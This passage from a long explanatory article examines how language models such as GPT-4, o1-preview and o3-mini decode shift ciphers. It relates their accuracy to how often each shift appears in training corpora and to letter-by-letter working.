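Outsiders can't check this directly for GPT-4, because companies rarely give details of the data behind their commercial models (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024, *Dolma*). *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compares models trained on different corpora and finds that scores on many standard benchmarks depend closely on how well the words in the corpus match those in the benchmark.

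C4 is also a heavily filtered sample of the web, and some of its filters affect how much cipher text it contains. Its makers kept a page only if a language detector gave it at least a 99% probability of being English. A page written mostly in rot-13 would probably fail this test, though an English page with a line or two of rot-13 would probably pass. They also removed every page with a curly bracket, to exclude code. This would remove most pages that print a cipher program in C, such as the one Spafford reposted in 1984, along with any explanation of the program on the same page.

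Other filters let enciphered text through. C4 keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark, and a rot-13 sentence passes because the cipher doesn't change punctuation. C4 also removes pages with words from a list of obscenities, but the list is in plain English, so it could miss offensive jokes like those that net.jokes users put in rot-13 to hide them from readers.

The filters generally remove more enciphered text and code than ordinary discussion of ciphers. Because the search counted discussion, they distort the count less than they would have distorted a search for words like "gur". OpenAI's filters were different. GPT-4 can write computer programs, so its training data must have included many pages of a kind that C4 excludes.

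A model trained on public data would avoid the problem, because researchers could search its actual training text. OLMo is such a model, trained on the three-trillion-token corpus Dolma, but McCoy and colleagues dropped it because its scores were too low. An open-data model stronger than OLMo would be a much better test of the frequency explanation than GPT-4, even if it were less capable overall.

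### The Pig Latin check

McCoy and colleagues compared C4 with a second corpus for another task, Pig Latin. This children's code moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". Speakers differ over words that begin with a vowel, so "art" can become "artway", "artay", "artyay" or "arthay".

The researchers searched for "pig latin" in C4 and in the Pile, an open corpus that mixes web pages with books, code, scientific papers and other sources. They read the results and counted the cases that made the variant clear:

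| Ending added to words that begin with a vowel | C4 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| -way | 32 (43%) | 68 (46%) |
| -ay | 22 (29%) | 46 (31%) |
| -yay | 12 (16%) | 26 (18%) |
| -hay | 9 (12%) | 8 (5%) |

The order is the same in both corpora, and the first three percentages are close. The share for -hay differs more, but it is based on 9 cases in one corpus and 8 in the other, and differences of this size are common in such small samples. C4 has 75 usable mentions of Pig Latin in 365 million documents, or about one for every five million.

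GPT-4's accuracy in translating English into four variants of Pig Latin ranged from 23% to 42%, and it also rose with the variant's frequency.

The agreement between C4 and the Pile is only partly reassuring because the two aren't independent. Part of the Pile comes from Common Crawl, the web-crawling project that also supplied C4. Both also differ from a 2003 survey by Vaux and Nevins, in which many more people chose -ay than -way. McCoy and colleagues suggest that people may use different variants online, or that preferences have changed since 2003.

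The relative frequencies of shift ciphers are also more likely to vary between corpora than those of Pig Latin variants. Rot-13 is found more on forums and rot-3 more in textbooks, so their frequencies depend on how much of each source a corpus contains. There is no obvious reason for the Pig Latin forms "artway" and "artay" to appear on different kinds of pages. McCoy and colleagues describe searching for shift ciphers only in C4, so there is no comparison with the Pile for shift ciphers, the task where it matters most.

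### GPT-4 ranks the common shifts differently

GPT-4 did worse on rot-13 than on the less common rot-1 and rot-3, the one result that McCoy and colleagues couldn't explain. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since even the smaller gap, 25 points between rot-13 and rot-3, is nearly four standard errors.

Their suggestion that GPT-4's training data had a different mix of documents is based on where people use each cipher. Rot-13 is most common on forums, while rot-1 and rot-3 appear mainly in texts that explain shift ciphers. If OpenAI used more explanatory writing and fewer forum posts, rot-1 and rot-3 could be more common in GPT-4's data than in C4. In the notation above, d would be larger for those two shifts than for rot-13.

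This is plausible, but GPT-3.5's results make it less convincing. That model could decode only rot-13, which fits the order in C4. Both models come from OpenAI, so the suggestion requires the mix of documents to have changed a good deal between them. That is possible, but there is no independent evidence for it.

The type of document could matter even if the two corpora had the same mix. Explanatory texts tend to contain paired examples, so each mention of rot-3 might teach a model more than each mention of rot-13. This alone doesn't explain GPT-3.5's results either, since that model should also have benefited from the pairs. Perhaps larger models learn more from explanations than smaller ones do, but McCoy and colleagues didn't test this. Alternatively, frequency may matter less once a shift is common enough for the model to learn it, in which case something else would determine the order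 of the three shifts.

A similar mismatch appears in a newer model. In *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Gross, Kaya and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write single common words in ten ciphers. Half the prompts gave the word, and the other half gave only a short definition of it. The prompts included two or three examples, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, got 12 of 30 right with a shift of 3 but only 5 of 30 with ROT13.

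The gap could be luck, since chance alone would produce one at least this large in about one in twelve such comparisons. The task was also encoding, not decoding. The other models' results can't show whether the gap is real, because Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B got zero on both ciphers and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 30 out of 30 on both.

Another experiment by Gross and colleagues agrees better with the C4 count. They used steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's internal activity to influence its output. When they steered Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, toward rot-7 or rot-21 on word puzzles and cipher translations, it answered mostly in rot-13. They concluded that the model fell back on shifts of 3 and 13 because it was more familiar with them. However, GPT-4o labeled the outputs, and it may tend to call scrambled text rot-13 because that is the best-known name. If the labels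 are right, this model defaulted to the most common shift in C4, but that doesn't show that it performs rot-13 more accurately than other shifts.

### Newer tools and other ciphers

Repeating the count would be much easier now. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine for exact phrases, with a public website, that covers the open corpora C4, the Pile, Dolma and RedPajama. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a related system for exact searches of internet-scale text. Checking all 54 strings in the four corpora would take 216 searches. Somebody would still have to read the results, because some matches could refer to genes rather than ciphers. Searching for enciphered word pairs such as "vm aol" with the same tools would count examples of enciphered text rather than mentions of ciphers.

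There seems to be no newer count of the 25 shifts, either in these four corpora or in FineWeb, a more recent collection of web text, so the 2023 count is still the main evidence on how common each shift is.

*All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2026) found a similar pattern with other kinds of ciphers. Across 28 ciphers, models reasoned better in those that are more common in pretraining data.

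*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) compares Morse code with Bacon's cipher, which replaces each letter with a group of five As and Bs. A message takes 6.9 times as many tokens in Morse code and 7.9 times as many in Bacon's cipher. Models were much better at Morse code, which the paper attributes to the many dot-and-dash patterns in training data. The extra length can't explain much of the difference, since it is similar for both. But Morse code and Bacon's cipher, unlike two shift ciphers, use quite different rules, and either set of rules might be easier for a model to learn.

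## GPT-4 decoding single words letter by letter

Direct prompting shows researchers only the final answer, so when GPT-4 got a rot-12 message wrong, they couldn't tell whether it had shifted a few letters incorrectly or hadn't shifted any. In 2024, Prabhakar and colleagues had the model write down each letter as it decoded, which let them compare those letters with its final answer. They mostly analyzed the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

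The aim was to find out whether writing out its steps leads a model to apply the rule or only helps it draw on memory. On most tasks the two produce similar scores. Shift ciphers can distinguish them because, as Prabhakar and colleagues point out on a poster about the work, the simplest shift is 1 and the most common is 13. A model should therefore be more accurate on small shifts if it is counting letters, and on 13 if it is relying on memory.

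### The words and the four prompts

The 2023 tests used whole sentences, but Prabhakar and colleagues used single seven-letter words, each made of a three-letter token followed by a four-letter one. The answers therefore all have the same length and token pattern, though the encoded words can still split into tokens in different ways.

Joining tokens like this produces nonsense as well as real words. The researchers used GPT-2 to score how probable each string was after "The word is", then sorted the strings into five bins evenly spaced by log probability. The top bin contains words like "mariner", "shrines" and "paywall", and the bottom bin contains strings like "xcbrouw" and "levjspx". They tested GPT-4 on 100 words from each bin at all 25 shifts, or 12,500 messages per prompt, and set aside another 50 words per bin to check a statistical model of the results. They ran each test once, at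 temperature 0.

There were four prompts, each with one solved example:

| Prompt | What it provides | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The rule, and "fgnl" with its translation, "stay" | The answer |
| Letter by letter | The same example, worked one letter per line (f to s, g to t, and so on) | One line per letter, then the answer |
| Letters with arithmetic | A key that numbers the letters from 0, and the decoding formula | A subtraction for each letter, then the answer |
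| Numbers only | The formula, and "5,6,13,11" decoded as "18,19,0,24" | A subtraction for each number, then the list of results |

GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts with the direct prompt and averaged 32% with the letter-by-letter prompt. It did better on letters with arithmetic and was nearly perfect on numbers alone.

### Why numbers were so much easier

The numbers-only task uses the same cipher but replaces each letter with its position in the alphabet, counting from 0, so 5, 6, 13 and 11 stand for f, g, n and l, and 18, 19, 0 and 24 spell "stay". GPT-4 made few errors, mostly because it added extra steps and reached the researchers' 200-token output limit. It also handled a mistake in the instructions, which described the numbers as returning to 1 after 26, although the example used 0.

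Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had the core reasoning abilities to decode shift ciphers nearly perfectly. This is clearly right for the arithmetic. GPT-4 could subtract 12, wrap round and keep its place through seven items about as reliably as it could with 13, so its failures on rot-12 text didn't come from being unable to carry out the formula.

But the numbers-only prompt also provides more help than the letter-by-letter one. It includes the formula, and the model doesn't need to know that n is the fourteenth letter. Some of the difference between 32% and nearly 100% must come from this help.

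The arithmetic prompt for letters is a fairer comparison because it supplies both the formula and the key. It adds only two steps to the numbers-only task, looking up each letter in the key and converting the result back to a letter. GPT-4's accuracy with this prompt still varied by shift and was highest at 13, so something about letters must have interfered with a procedure that worked on numbers alone. One likely cause is that letters form words, so the model's expectations about English can influence the answer. Another is that the model had seen some ciphers before, written in letters.

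The near-perfect scores on numbers are also consistent with the frequency explanation, which predicts that a model will do well on common tasks. Subtracting small numbers is far more common in web text than rot-12, so the numbers-only prompt turned a rare task into a common one.

### Four predictions and a step count

Prabhakar and colleagues considered four ways in which a model might decode, each with its own curve of accuracy against shift:

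- **Symbolic reasoning** applies the exact rule. Accuracy is 100% at every shift, so the curve is a flat line at the top.
- **Noisy reasoning** applies the rule in small steps that can each go wrong. Accuracy falls as the number of steps grows.
- **Memorization** depends on having seen the particular cipher. The curve follows shift frequency, with a tall peak at 13.
- **Probabilistic reasoning** looks for the most probable answer given the scrambled text. Probable words score well above improbable ones.

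A model can combine several of these, so the researchers looked for signs of each in the same data.

The noisy account needs a way to count steps. Each line of the written working covers one letter, but within that line the model still has to get from, say, n to a without writing anything down. The researchers treat this as a number of implicit steps, one for each place along the alphabet. For a shift of k, the model can go back k places or forward 26 − k, and the shorter route takes

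min(k, 26 − k)

steps. If each step has the same chance e of going wrong, and any error spoils the word, the chance of decoding a seven-letter word correctly is

(1 − e)^(7 × min(k, 26 − k))

Here is what this gives with an error rate of 1% per step, a number chosen only for illustration:

| Shift | Steps per letter | Steps per word | Words exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 25 | 1 | 7 | 93% |
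| 4 or 22 | 4 | 28 | 75% |
| 7 or 19 | 7 | 49 | 61% |
| 12 or 14 | 12 | 84 | 43% |
| 13 | 13 | 91 | 40% |

A model that could only count backward would need 25 steps per letter for rot-25, and would get just 17% of the words right.

GPT-4's accuracy fell from shift 1 to shift 12 and recovered toward shift 25, as the two-way version predicts. Rot-25 isn't one of the common shifts, and GPT-4 had scored under 3% on it with direct prompting, so writing out its steps evidently let it use something more general than its memory of three ciphers.

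However, the step count predicts the lowest accuracy at a shift of 13, where GPT-4's accuracy was highest. A more realistic error rate makes the mismatch worse. The average over all 25 shifts would fall to GPT-4's 32% if each step failed about 3% of the time, but the formula would then predict an accuracy below 7% for rot-13. At that shift, GPT-4 got 70% of the most probable words right and 26% of the least probable.

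Claude 3 Opus and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. Llama's results with the direct prompt are harder to interpret because Meta had trained it on worked solutions and it wrote out steps even when the prompt didn't request them.

### The right distance in the wrong direction

Some of GPT-4's errors followed a pattern. For shifts of 20 to 23, Prabhakar and colleagues worked out which shift GPT-4 had applied to each letter in its working. These shifts clustered at the correct shift, k, and its complement, 26 − k.

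Rot-20 turns t into n. The shortest way to decode n is to move forward six places to t. If the model moves the same distance backward instead, it gets h, which is the answer for a shift of 6. If GPT-4 had relied on a memorized table for rot-20, there would be no particular reason for it to produce letters from the table for rot-6, so these errors suggest that it was moving along the alphabet in some way.

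The same mix-up appeared with the arithmetic prompt, where the model has to subtract 20 and take the remainder. GPT-4 could evidently write out a formula and then give a letter that didn't follow from it.

This kind of mistake does not change the result for rot-13, because rot-13 is its own inverse. This gives rot-13 an advantage over neighboring shifts that is unrelated to its frequency.

Temperature also affected the scores. A model that followed an exact rule would give all of its probability to the correct next letter, so temperature would make no difference. In one comparison on rot-13, GPT-4's accuracy was 30.0% at temperature 0 and 0.33% at temperature 1, so it was giving a good deal of probability to wrong letters. The 30.0% is hard to reconcile with the other rot-13 scores, which were 70% in the top bin and 26% in the bottom one. If it is an average over all five bins, the middle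 three must have averaged less than the nonsense words in the bottom bin. Accuracy was clearly lower at temperature 1, but the exact numbers may not be reliable.

### The regression and its dependence on rot-13

To test the factors together, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's answers:

correct ~ input log probability + output log probability + shift frequency + k + min(k, 26 − k)

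The symbol "~" means "depends on". The input is the scrambled word and the output is the correct answer. GPT-2 scores both. Shift frequency is how often McCoy and colleagues found each shift in C4. The last two terms are the number of steps if the model only counts backward and the number if it takes the shorter route.

Output probability, shift frequency and both step counts were statistically significant, each with p < 10⁻¹⁵. The researchers conclude that GPT-4's decoding combined probability, memorization and noisy reasoning. The fitted curve follows the main trends in the scores, though not every detail.

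The result for shift frequency is less solid than its p-value suggests, because rot-13 dominates the count so much that the variable is nearly a yes-or-no marker for a shift of 13. GPT-4 did much better at that shift than the regression's other terms predict, but any other peculiarity of 13 could have produced a similar coefficient, including the fact that shifting 13 letters forward or backward gives the same result.

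Two checks would help show whether frequency matters beyond rot-13. One is to refit the model without rot-13 and see whether frequency still predicts accuracy among the other 24 shifts. The other is to replace the frequency count with a marker for rot-13 and see whether the fit gets worse. Prabhakar and colleagues report neither. They acknowledge that frequency and simplicity tend to go together at other shifts (rot-1, for example, is both common and easy), so they focus on rot-13 when they discuss memorization. The evidence for frequency in this experiment therefore comes almost entirely from one cipher.

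The p-value also assumes that the answers are independent. There are thousands of answers but only 25 shifts, and every answer at a given shift has the same frequency value. If some unmeasured property of a shift raises or lowers all of its scores together, the test has far less information about frequency than the number of answers implies. The same problem applies to the step counts. Output probability is less affected because it varies from word to word within each shift.

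### Sentences decoded step by step in 2023

Earlier work by McCoy and colleagues includes comparisons that the regression lacks. Besides prompting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly, they tried two prompts meant to make the models show their working on whole sentences. One just added "Make sure to think step by step" to the instructions. The other was a letter-by-letter prompt, which Prabhakar and colleagues later adapted.

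They chose the letter-by-letter format after informally trying several others, such as decoding a word at a time. They had expected shifting the whole sentence back one place at a time to work best, so that "Fgnl urer!" becomes "Efmk tqdq!", then "Delj spcp!", and so on. This breaks a shift of 13 into thirteen easy shifts of 1, but it didn't work as well as decoding letter by letter.

Both kinds of working raised accuracy substantially on decoding, though they seemed to lower it on encoding. The effect of working on the gap between common and rare shifts depended on the comparison. These are the p-values for GPT-4's decoding:

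| Comparison | Prompt | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 and rot-2 | Direct | < 10⁻⁷ |
| Rot-13 and rot-2 | "Think step by step" | < 10⁻⁴ |
| Rot-13 and rot-2 | Letter by letter | 0.22 |
| Rot-13 and rot-12 | Letter by letter | < 10⁻⁴ |

With the letter-by-letter prompt, the difference between rot-13 and rot-2 was no longer significant (p = 0.22). Common shifts may still have an advantage when the model writes out its working. If working lets a model count, it should help more with rot-2, which takes two steps per letter, than with rot-13, which takes thirteen. Rot-2 could then catch up even though memory still helps with rot-13. The test also used only 100 sentences, which may be too few to detect a remaining difference.

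Rot-12 takes one fewer step than rot-13, so counting can't explain why GPT-4 did better on rot-13. McCoy and colleagues originally chose rot-2 as their example of a rare shift and added the rot-12 test when discussing the non-significant result. Choosing a comparison after seeing the data usually weakens it, but this one has a good justification independent of the data, and the p-value is very small.

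The models also did better on rot-3 than on rot-2 when they wrote out their working. This fits the frequency explanation without involving rot-13, since rot-3 is more common than rot-2 in C4. The noisy account predicts the opposite order because rot-3 takes more steps, and rot-3 has no advantage when a model mixes up its directions.

Output probability remained significant with every prompt. For letter-by-letter decoding the p-value was below 10⁻⁸, so the plausibility of the sentence still affected the answer even when the model wrote down each letter.

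### Right answers from wrong working

In the single-word tests, GPT-4 decodes a word letter by letter and then writes the whole word. Suppose it decodes the letters as s, t, a and z. Joining them gives "staz". If GPT-4 writes "stay" instead, it has replaced its own result with a more probable word. This helps if the z was a mistake and hurts if the correct answer was "staz".

Prabhakar and colleagues sorted GPT-4's answers at two shifts by whether the letters in the working spelled the correct word and whether the final answer was correct. Each row covers 100 words, from either the most probable or the least probable bin:

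| Words and shift | Working right, answer right | Working right, answer wrong | Working wrong, answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable, rot-4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Probable, rot-13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Improbable, rot-4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Improbable, rot-13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

For the probable words, GPT-4 reached the right answer despite wrong working 34% of the time on rot-4 and 55% on rot-13. These cases made up more than half of its correct answers on each cipher. When its working was wrong, it still reached the right answer 46% of the time on rot-4 and 65% on rot-13.

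With improbable words on rot-4, GPT-4 mostly introduced errors when its final answer differed from its letter-by-letter decoding. It spelled out 21 of those words correctly, then gave a different answer for 14 of them. We would expect this from a model whose answers depend on how likely a word is as well as on its working, but not from one that only applied the rule.

Probability doesn't explain the difference between the two shifts, though, because the words are the same. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had two ways to reach the answer on rot-13. It could use the letters in its working, or it could recall the plain word directly from the scrambled one, as it does under direct prompting. It might have used both when it wrote the final answer, so memory could correct a mistake in the working. On rot-4, it probably had to rely on the working alone, since it could hardly decode that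 cipher at all without it.

The nonsense words are the best evidence for this, because a model can't use its knowledge of English to guess a word like "xcbrouw", as it could to correct "marinar" to "mariner". GPT-4 still got 19 nonsense words right on rot-13 after making mistakes in its working, compared with 1 on rot-4. The information must have come from somewhere other than the working and knowledge of English, and the obvious source is the scrambled word itself.

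The difference may be partly due to how many letters GPT-4 got wrong in each working. A word with one wrong letter is easier to repair than a word with three, so if the wrong workings on rot-4 had more wrong letters, some of the difference would appear without any second route. The table doesn't give the number of wrong letters in each working, but counting them would settle this.

The row totals show that GPT-4 did better on rot-13, the most common cipher, than on rot-4 only when it stated its final answer. Its working spelled the word correctly 16 times in 100 on rot-13 for both kinds of words, compared with 26 and 21 times on rot-4. Its final answers were correct 70 and 26 times on rot-13, compared with 53 and 8 times on rot-4.

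GPT-4 may have remembered some of the rot-13 letter pairs too, because 16% is much better than counting would predict. If the error rate per step is set to match the working on rot-4, the step formula gives about 1% for rot-13. The other possible explanation is that GPT-4's errors didn't build up step by step as the formula assumes.

Prabhakar and colleagues write that final answers were generally less accurate than the working, but in the table only the row for improbable words on rot-4 shows this. They were describing a chart that covers all 25 shifts, so the two shifts in the table may be unusual. Their poster describes the individual letters as usually correct, which is compatible with the table. If a model has an independent 77% chance of getting each letter right, it will spell only 16% of seven-letter words correctly.

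### Hidden letters and faulty examples

GPT-4 often departed from its working, so the letters it wrote might not matter much, and writing more text might help just by giving the model more computation before it answers. Prabhakar and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 go through the same lines but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In a second version, they also told it to think about the correct letter each time without writing it down.

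Both versions had similar accuracy to direct prompting, and many of the answers were common words related to ciphers or computing, such as "encryption", "decoded" and "Javascript". GPT-4 needed the actual letters written out. Even when some of the letters are wrong, they narrow down the possible words a great deal, which is probably why the model could recover so many words.

The quality of the solved example mattered much less. In one test, the researchers replaced the decoded letters in the example with random ones. In another, the instructions described rot-13 but the example used rot-14. GPT-4's accuracy stayed about the same in both cases. This result suggests that GPT-4 took the format from the example and the shift from the instructions. It also makes it less likely that GPT-4 decoded messages by copying letter pairs from the example, since many of those pairs were wrong.

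### The dispute over "noisy reasoning"

Some online commenters have objected to the idea that falling accuracy is a sign of reasoning. One objection is that the evidence shows only that GPT-4 is better at rot-5 than at rot-10, which is weak evidence for or against reasoning. Perhaps the model had learned many small rules, such as "b comes after a" and "c comes after b", and could chain only a few of them before making a mistake. Accuracy would then fall as the shift grew, just as in the noisy account, but critics would call this a collection of heuristics rather than reasoning.

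In shift ciphers, the most common shift is not the simplest. A model that relied only on shallow tricks tied to familiar examples should do best on the most common shift and poorly on the rest, while a model with a general procedure should do best on the simplest shifts. GPT-4 had a peak in accuracy at a shift of 13, which fits reliance on familiar examples, but writing out its working also raised its scores on small shifts by more than memorization would predict.

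Rot-1 is a poor example for this reply because it is both simple and common. Shifts just below 26 are better examples because they are simple but not among the most common. Memory of those ciphers would hardly explain GPT-4's improvement from rot-20 to rot-25 or its tendency to shift letters the right distance in the wrong direction.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If small rules about neighboring letters can combine to decode shifts that the model has rarely seen, they amount to a general procedure, even if it is unreliable over long distances. The critics object that "reasoning" is too vague a word for this, and one preferred to distinguish solutions that generalize from solutions that a model has memorized. In those terms, GPT-4 had some of both. But almost any computation can be described as a large enough collection of simple rules, so the critics' account is testable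 only if it specifies what the rules are and how they combine.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a continuing argument about newer models. Some researchers accept that written working improves answers but doubt that it shows how a model reached them. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks the text mainly helps a model retrieve something like the right answer, as mumbling can jog a person's memory. His lab found in 2025 that replacing a model's correct working with incorrect or irrelevant text didn't hurt its performance on a formal reasoning task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, and says that the company's model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, reasons like a human.

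GPT-4's cipher results partly support both sides. Its written steps often didn't match its answer, as Kambhampati would expect, but replacing the letters in those steps with asterisks removed their benefit entirely. The essay also describes a 2024 paper in which strings of dots worked in place of readable steps. Training probably explains the difference, since Prabhakar and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that models can reason silently when explicitly trained to, and GPT-4 wasn't.

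Researchers could test the critics' version by examining a model's internals. If the model decodes by chaining small rules, they should find components that move a letter one place along the alphabet, and others that repeat or combine those moves. For rot-13, they might also find a separate path that produces the answer directly. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4's weights, but Meta has released those of Llama 3.1, which showed similar trends on the same words.

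## o1-preview and later reasoning models

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was one of the first reasoning models. It writes out its working every time, whereas GPT-4 did so only when prompted to. Companies train reasoning models to write long working before they answer by using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. McCoy and colleagues had traced GPT-4's trouble with rare shifts to its training on next-word prediction, so a model with a second kind of training might not have had the same trouble.

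Within three weeks of o1-preview's release, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reran some of their earlier tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Each question was fairly expensive, so they left out the largest tests and, for shift ciphers, compared only rot-13 with rot-12.

### Ordinary and strange sentences

On ordinary sentences, o1-preview decoded rot-12 about as accurately as rot-13. But it decoded rot-13 more accurately than rot-12 on both of the less probable sets from the earlier tests, the sentences with unlikely words and the shuffled sentences.

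o1-preview's accuracy on shift ciphers fell from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable, while GPT-4's fell from 51% to 13%. o1-preview was far more accurate in both cases, but its accuracy dropped by 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. If errors on different letters were independent, o1-preview would have gotten about one letter in 960 wrong on the most probable answers and one in 106 on the least probable, a ninefold difference. The same calculation gives a threefold difference for GPT-4.

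McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why a reasoning model might still favor probable text. It produces its reasoning one token at a time, as GPT-4 did, so the same bias could affect every step. It may also compare several lines of reasoning and select one that leads to a plausible answer.

OpenAI hides o1-preview's reasoning, so outsiders can't check either idea on that model, but some other reasoning models show theirs. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested two of these, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, on decoding nonsense words. QwQ-32B often flagged its decoded text as possibly wrong because it wasn't English, and hit its token limit before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 correctly decoded the one message it was given, after long reasoning that raised many of the same doubts. This fits the second idea well.

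### Ceiling effects

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that all scores are near 100%, which hides real differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets one letter in 10,000 wrong on rot-13 and one in 2,000 wrong on rot-12. It would decode 99% and 96% of 80-letter messages perfectly, and 100 test sentences are too few to reliably detect a difference that small. If harder sentences made errors ten times as common on both ciphers, the scores would fall to 92% and 67%. The difference would then be obvious, even though the error rate on rot-12 is five times the rate on rot-13 in both cases.

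McCoy and colleagues made two of their tasks harder for this reason. Besides the ciphers, they tested o1-preview on sorting words into alphabetical order (common) and reverse alphabetical order (rare). On the original lists, it did about equally well at both. When every word began with "i", so that the model had to compare later letters, it did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order.

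A ceiling probably explains only part of the result for the ciphers, because 92% leaves some room for improvement. By the same arithmetic, a cipher with twice the error rate would have scored about 85%, a difference that would be easy to miss in 100 sentences, but one with five times the error rate would have scored about 66%. The final answers for the two ciphers must therefore have been fairly close in accuracy on ordinary sentences. Possibly, with either cipher, o1-preview could notice when a mistake made a sentence stop making sense, and go back to fix it. It would have much less to check against when decoding a shuffled sentence.

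### The length of the hidden working

OpenAI did reveal how many tokens the hidden reasoning used. o1-preview used far more on rot-12 than on rot-13, so rot-12 was harder by this measure, even though accuracy on the two was nearly identical. The first version of the paper reversed this comparison in the chart's caption, but its main text is clear, and McCoy and colleagues posted a second version two days later to fix a typo in that caption.

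The same thing happened with acronyms, which are commonly formed from the first letter of each word and rarely from the second. Accuracy was 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but the rare one took far more tokens. On the other three tasks (sorting, Pig Latin and a simple linear function), the common and rare versions took almost the same number of tokens.

The length of a model's reasoning can show that one cipher is harder than another even when accuracy is the same on both, because the model can vary how long it works on each problem. If it continues until its answer passes its own checks, a harder cipher will lead to longer reasoning before it leads to more mistakes.

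Evidence from other tasks supports using length this way. On the questions in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of thinking, token use rose roughly exponentially with difficulty for nearly every model. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, wrote more when a sum in digits required carrying, at low, medium and high effort settings alike. *Think Fast* (2026) measures a question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed for it. Models' results on that scale closely match their results on a scale based on how long people take (R² = 0.95).

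But length is a poor guide when comparing different models. In *OckBench* (2025), the small Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right, while a much larger model from the same family averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. The rot-12 and rot-13 comparison avoids this problem because it uses one model.

A more serious concern is that some of the extra tokens may have been unnecessary, since a model can reach the right answer and then keep checking it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) therefore defines difficulty as the length of the shortest working that lets the model answer correctly, and ignores the rest. Nobody outside OpenAI can apply this definition to o1-preview, because that requires cutting the working off at different places. The token counts alone don't show whether o1-preview needed the extra tokens it used on rot-12, or whether it was less sure of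 an unfamiliar cipher and checked more.

### Eighteen models on all 25 shifts

The broadest later test is in *STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a paper about how to write prompts. Shift ciphers were one of its tasks. For each task, a model is given three example questions without answers and writes a plan for solving each one. It then combines the plans into a general instruction, which it uses on new questions of the same kind.

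They used the seven-letter words from the most probable of Prabhakar and colleagues' five bins, with 25 words for each shift, or 625 per model. One of them is "fkrrvhg", which is "choosed" in rot-3. The prompts told models to write out their deductions and not to use code. These are some of the scores, averaged over all 25 shifts:

| Model | Plain step-by-step prompt | Strategy-Induct prompt |
|---|---|---|
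| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 38.6% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.2% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 93.6% | 96.8% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 98.4% | 98.4% |

The reasoning models in the paper are Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The paper appeared in May 2026, but every model in it dates from 2024 or early 2025.

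At high effort, o3-mini got only 10 of the 625 words wrong. Even if all ten were on the 22 uncommon shifts (those other than 1, 3 and 13), it decoded 98% of the words on those shifts. By the same calculation, GPT-4o decoded at least 77% of them with the plain prompt. Both models had clearly learned something that works on many shifts besides the three common ones.

These were single words, though. If o3-mini made mistakes at the same rate per letter on 80-letter messages, it would get about one in six messages wrong.

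Answer format also affects scores. When a third prompt told models to describe a strategy before solving the problem, o3-mini scored 24.6% at high effort. Chen and colleagues attribute this to answers in the wrong format. If so, the score does not show that the model was unable to decode the text.

### Uncommon shifts, wrapping and rot-10

For the largest model in each family and for the reasoning models, Chen and colleagues chart the difference between the two prompts' results at each shift, rather than accuracy. The charts therefore show where the new prompt helped, but not whether a model was better at rot-13 than at rot-12.

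Among the ordinary models, the prompt helped more on the less common shifts. Chen and colleagues suggest that this was because it explained how to wrap around the end of the alphabet.

This could explain gains on large shifts better than gains on small ones. A model that decodes rot-20 by counting backward has to wrap whenever the original letter is from g to z, but with rot-2 it wraps only for y and z. Rot-1 and rot-3 also require very little wrapping, while rot-13 requires it for half the alphabet.

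A simpler possible explanation is that the larger gains on uncommon shifts are another ceiling effect. If a model already does well on the common shifts, a better prompt has little room to improve its scores there, even if the prompt's advice is equally good for every shift.

The oddest results were on rot-10, where the new prompt noticeably improved Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy but lowered GPT-4o's. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o often got the alphabet positions of s (19th) and t (20th) wrong. That explains the individual mistakes, but not why accuracy fell on rot-10 in particular. In rot-10, s decodes to i, and t decodes to j, which is rare. In rot-14, s decodes to e, the most common letter in English, and in rot-15 t does, so confusion about these letters should reduce accuracy at least as much on those ciphers.

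Some of the variation may be due to chance. With 25 words per shift, each word changes the score by 4 percentage points, and a score near 80% has a standard error of 8 points. In a comparison of 25 shifts across several models, chance alone is likely to produce an unusual score for at least one shift.

### Smaller tests from 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no published test of the leading models of late 2026 on all 25 shifts, with reasoning on and off. Other tests cover one or a few shifts, mostly with older models.

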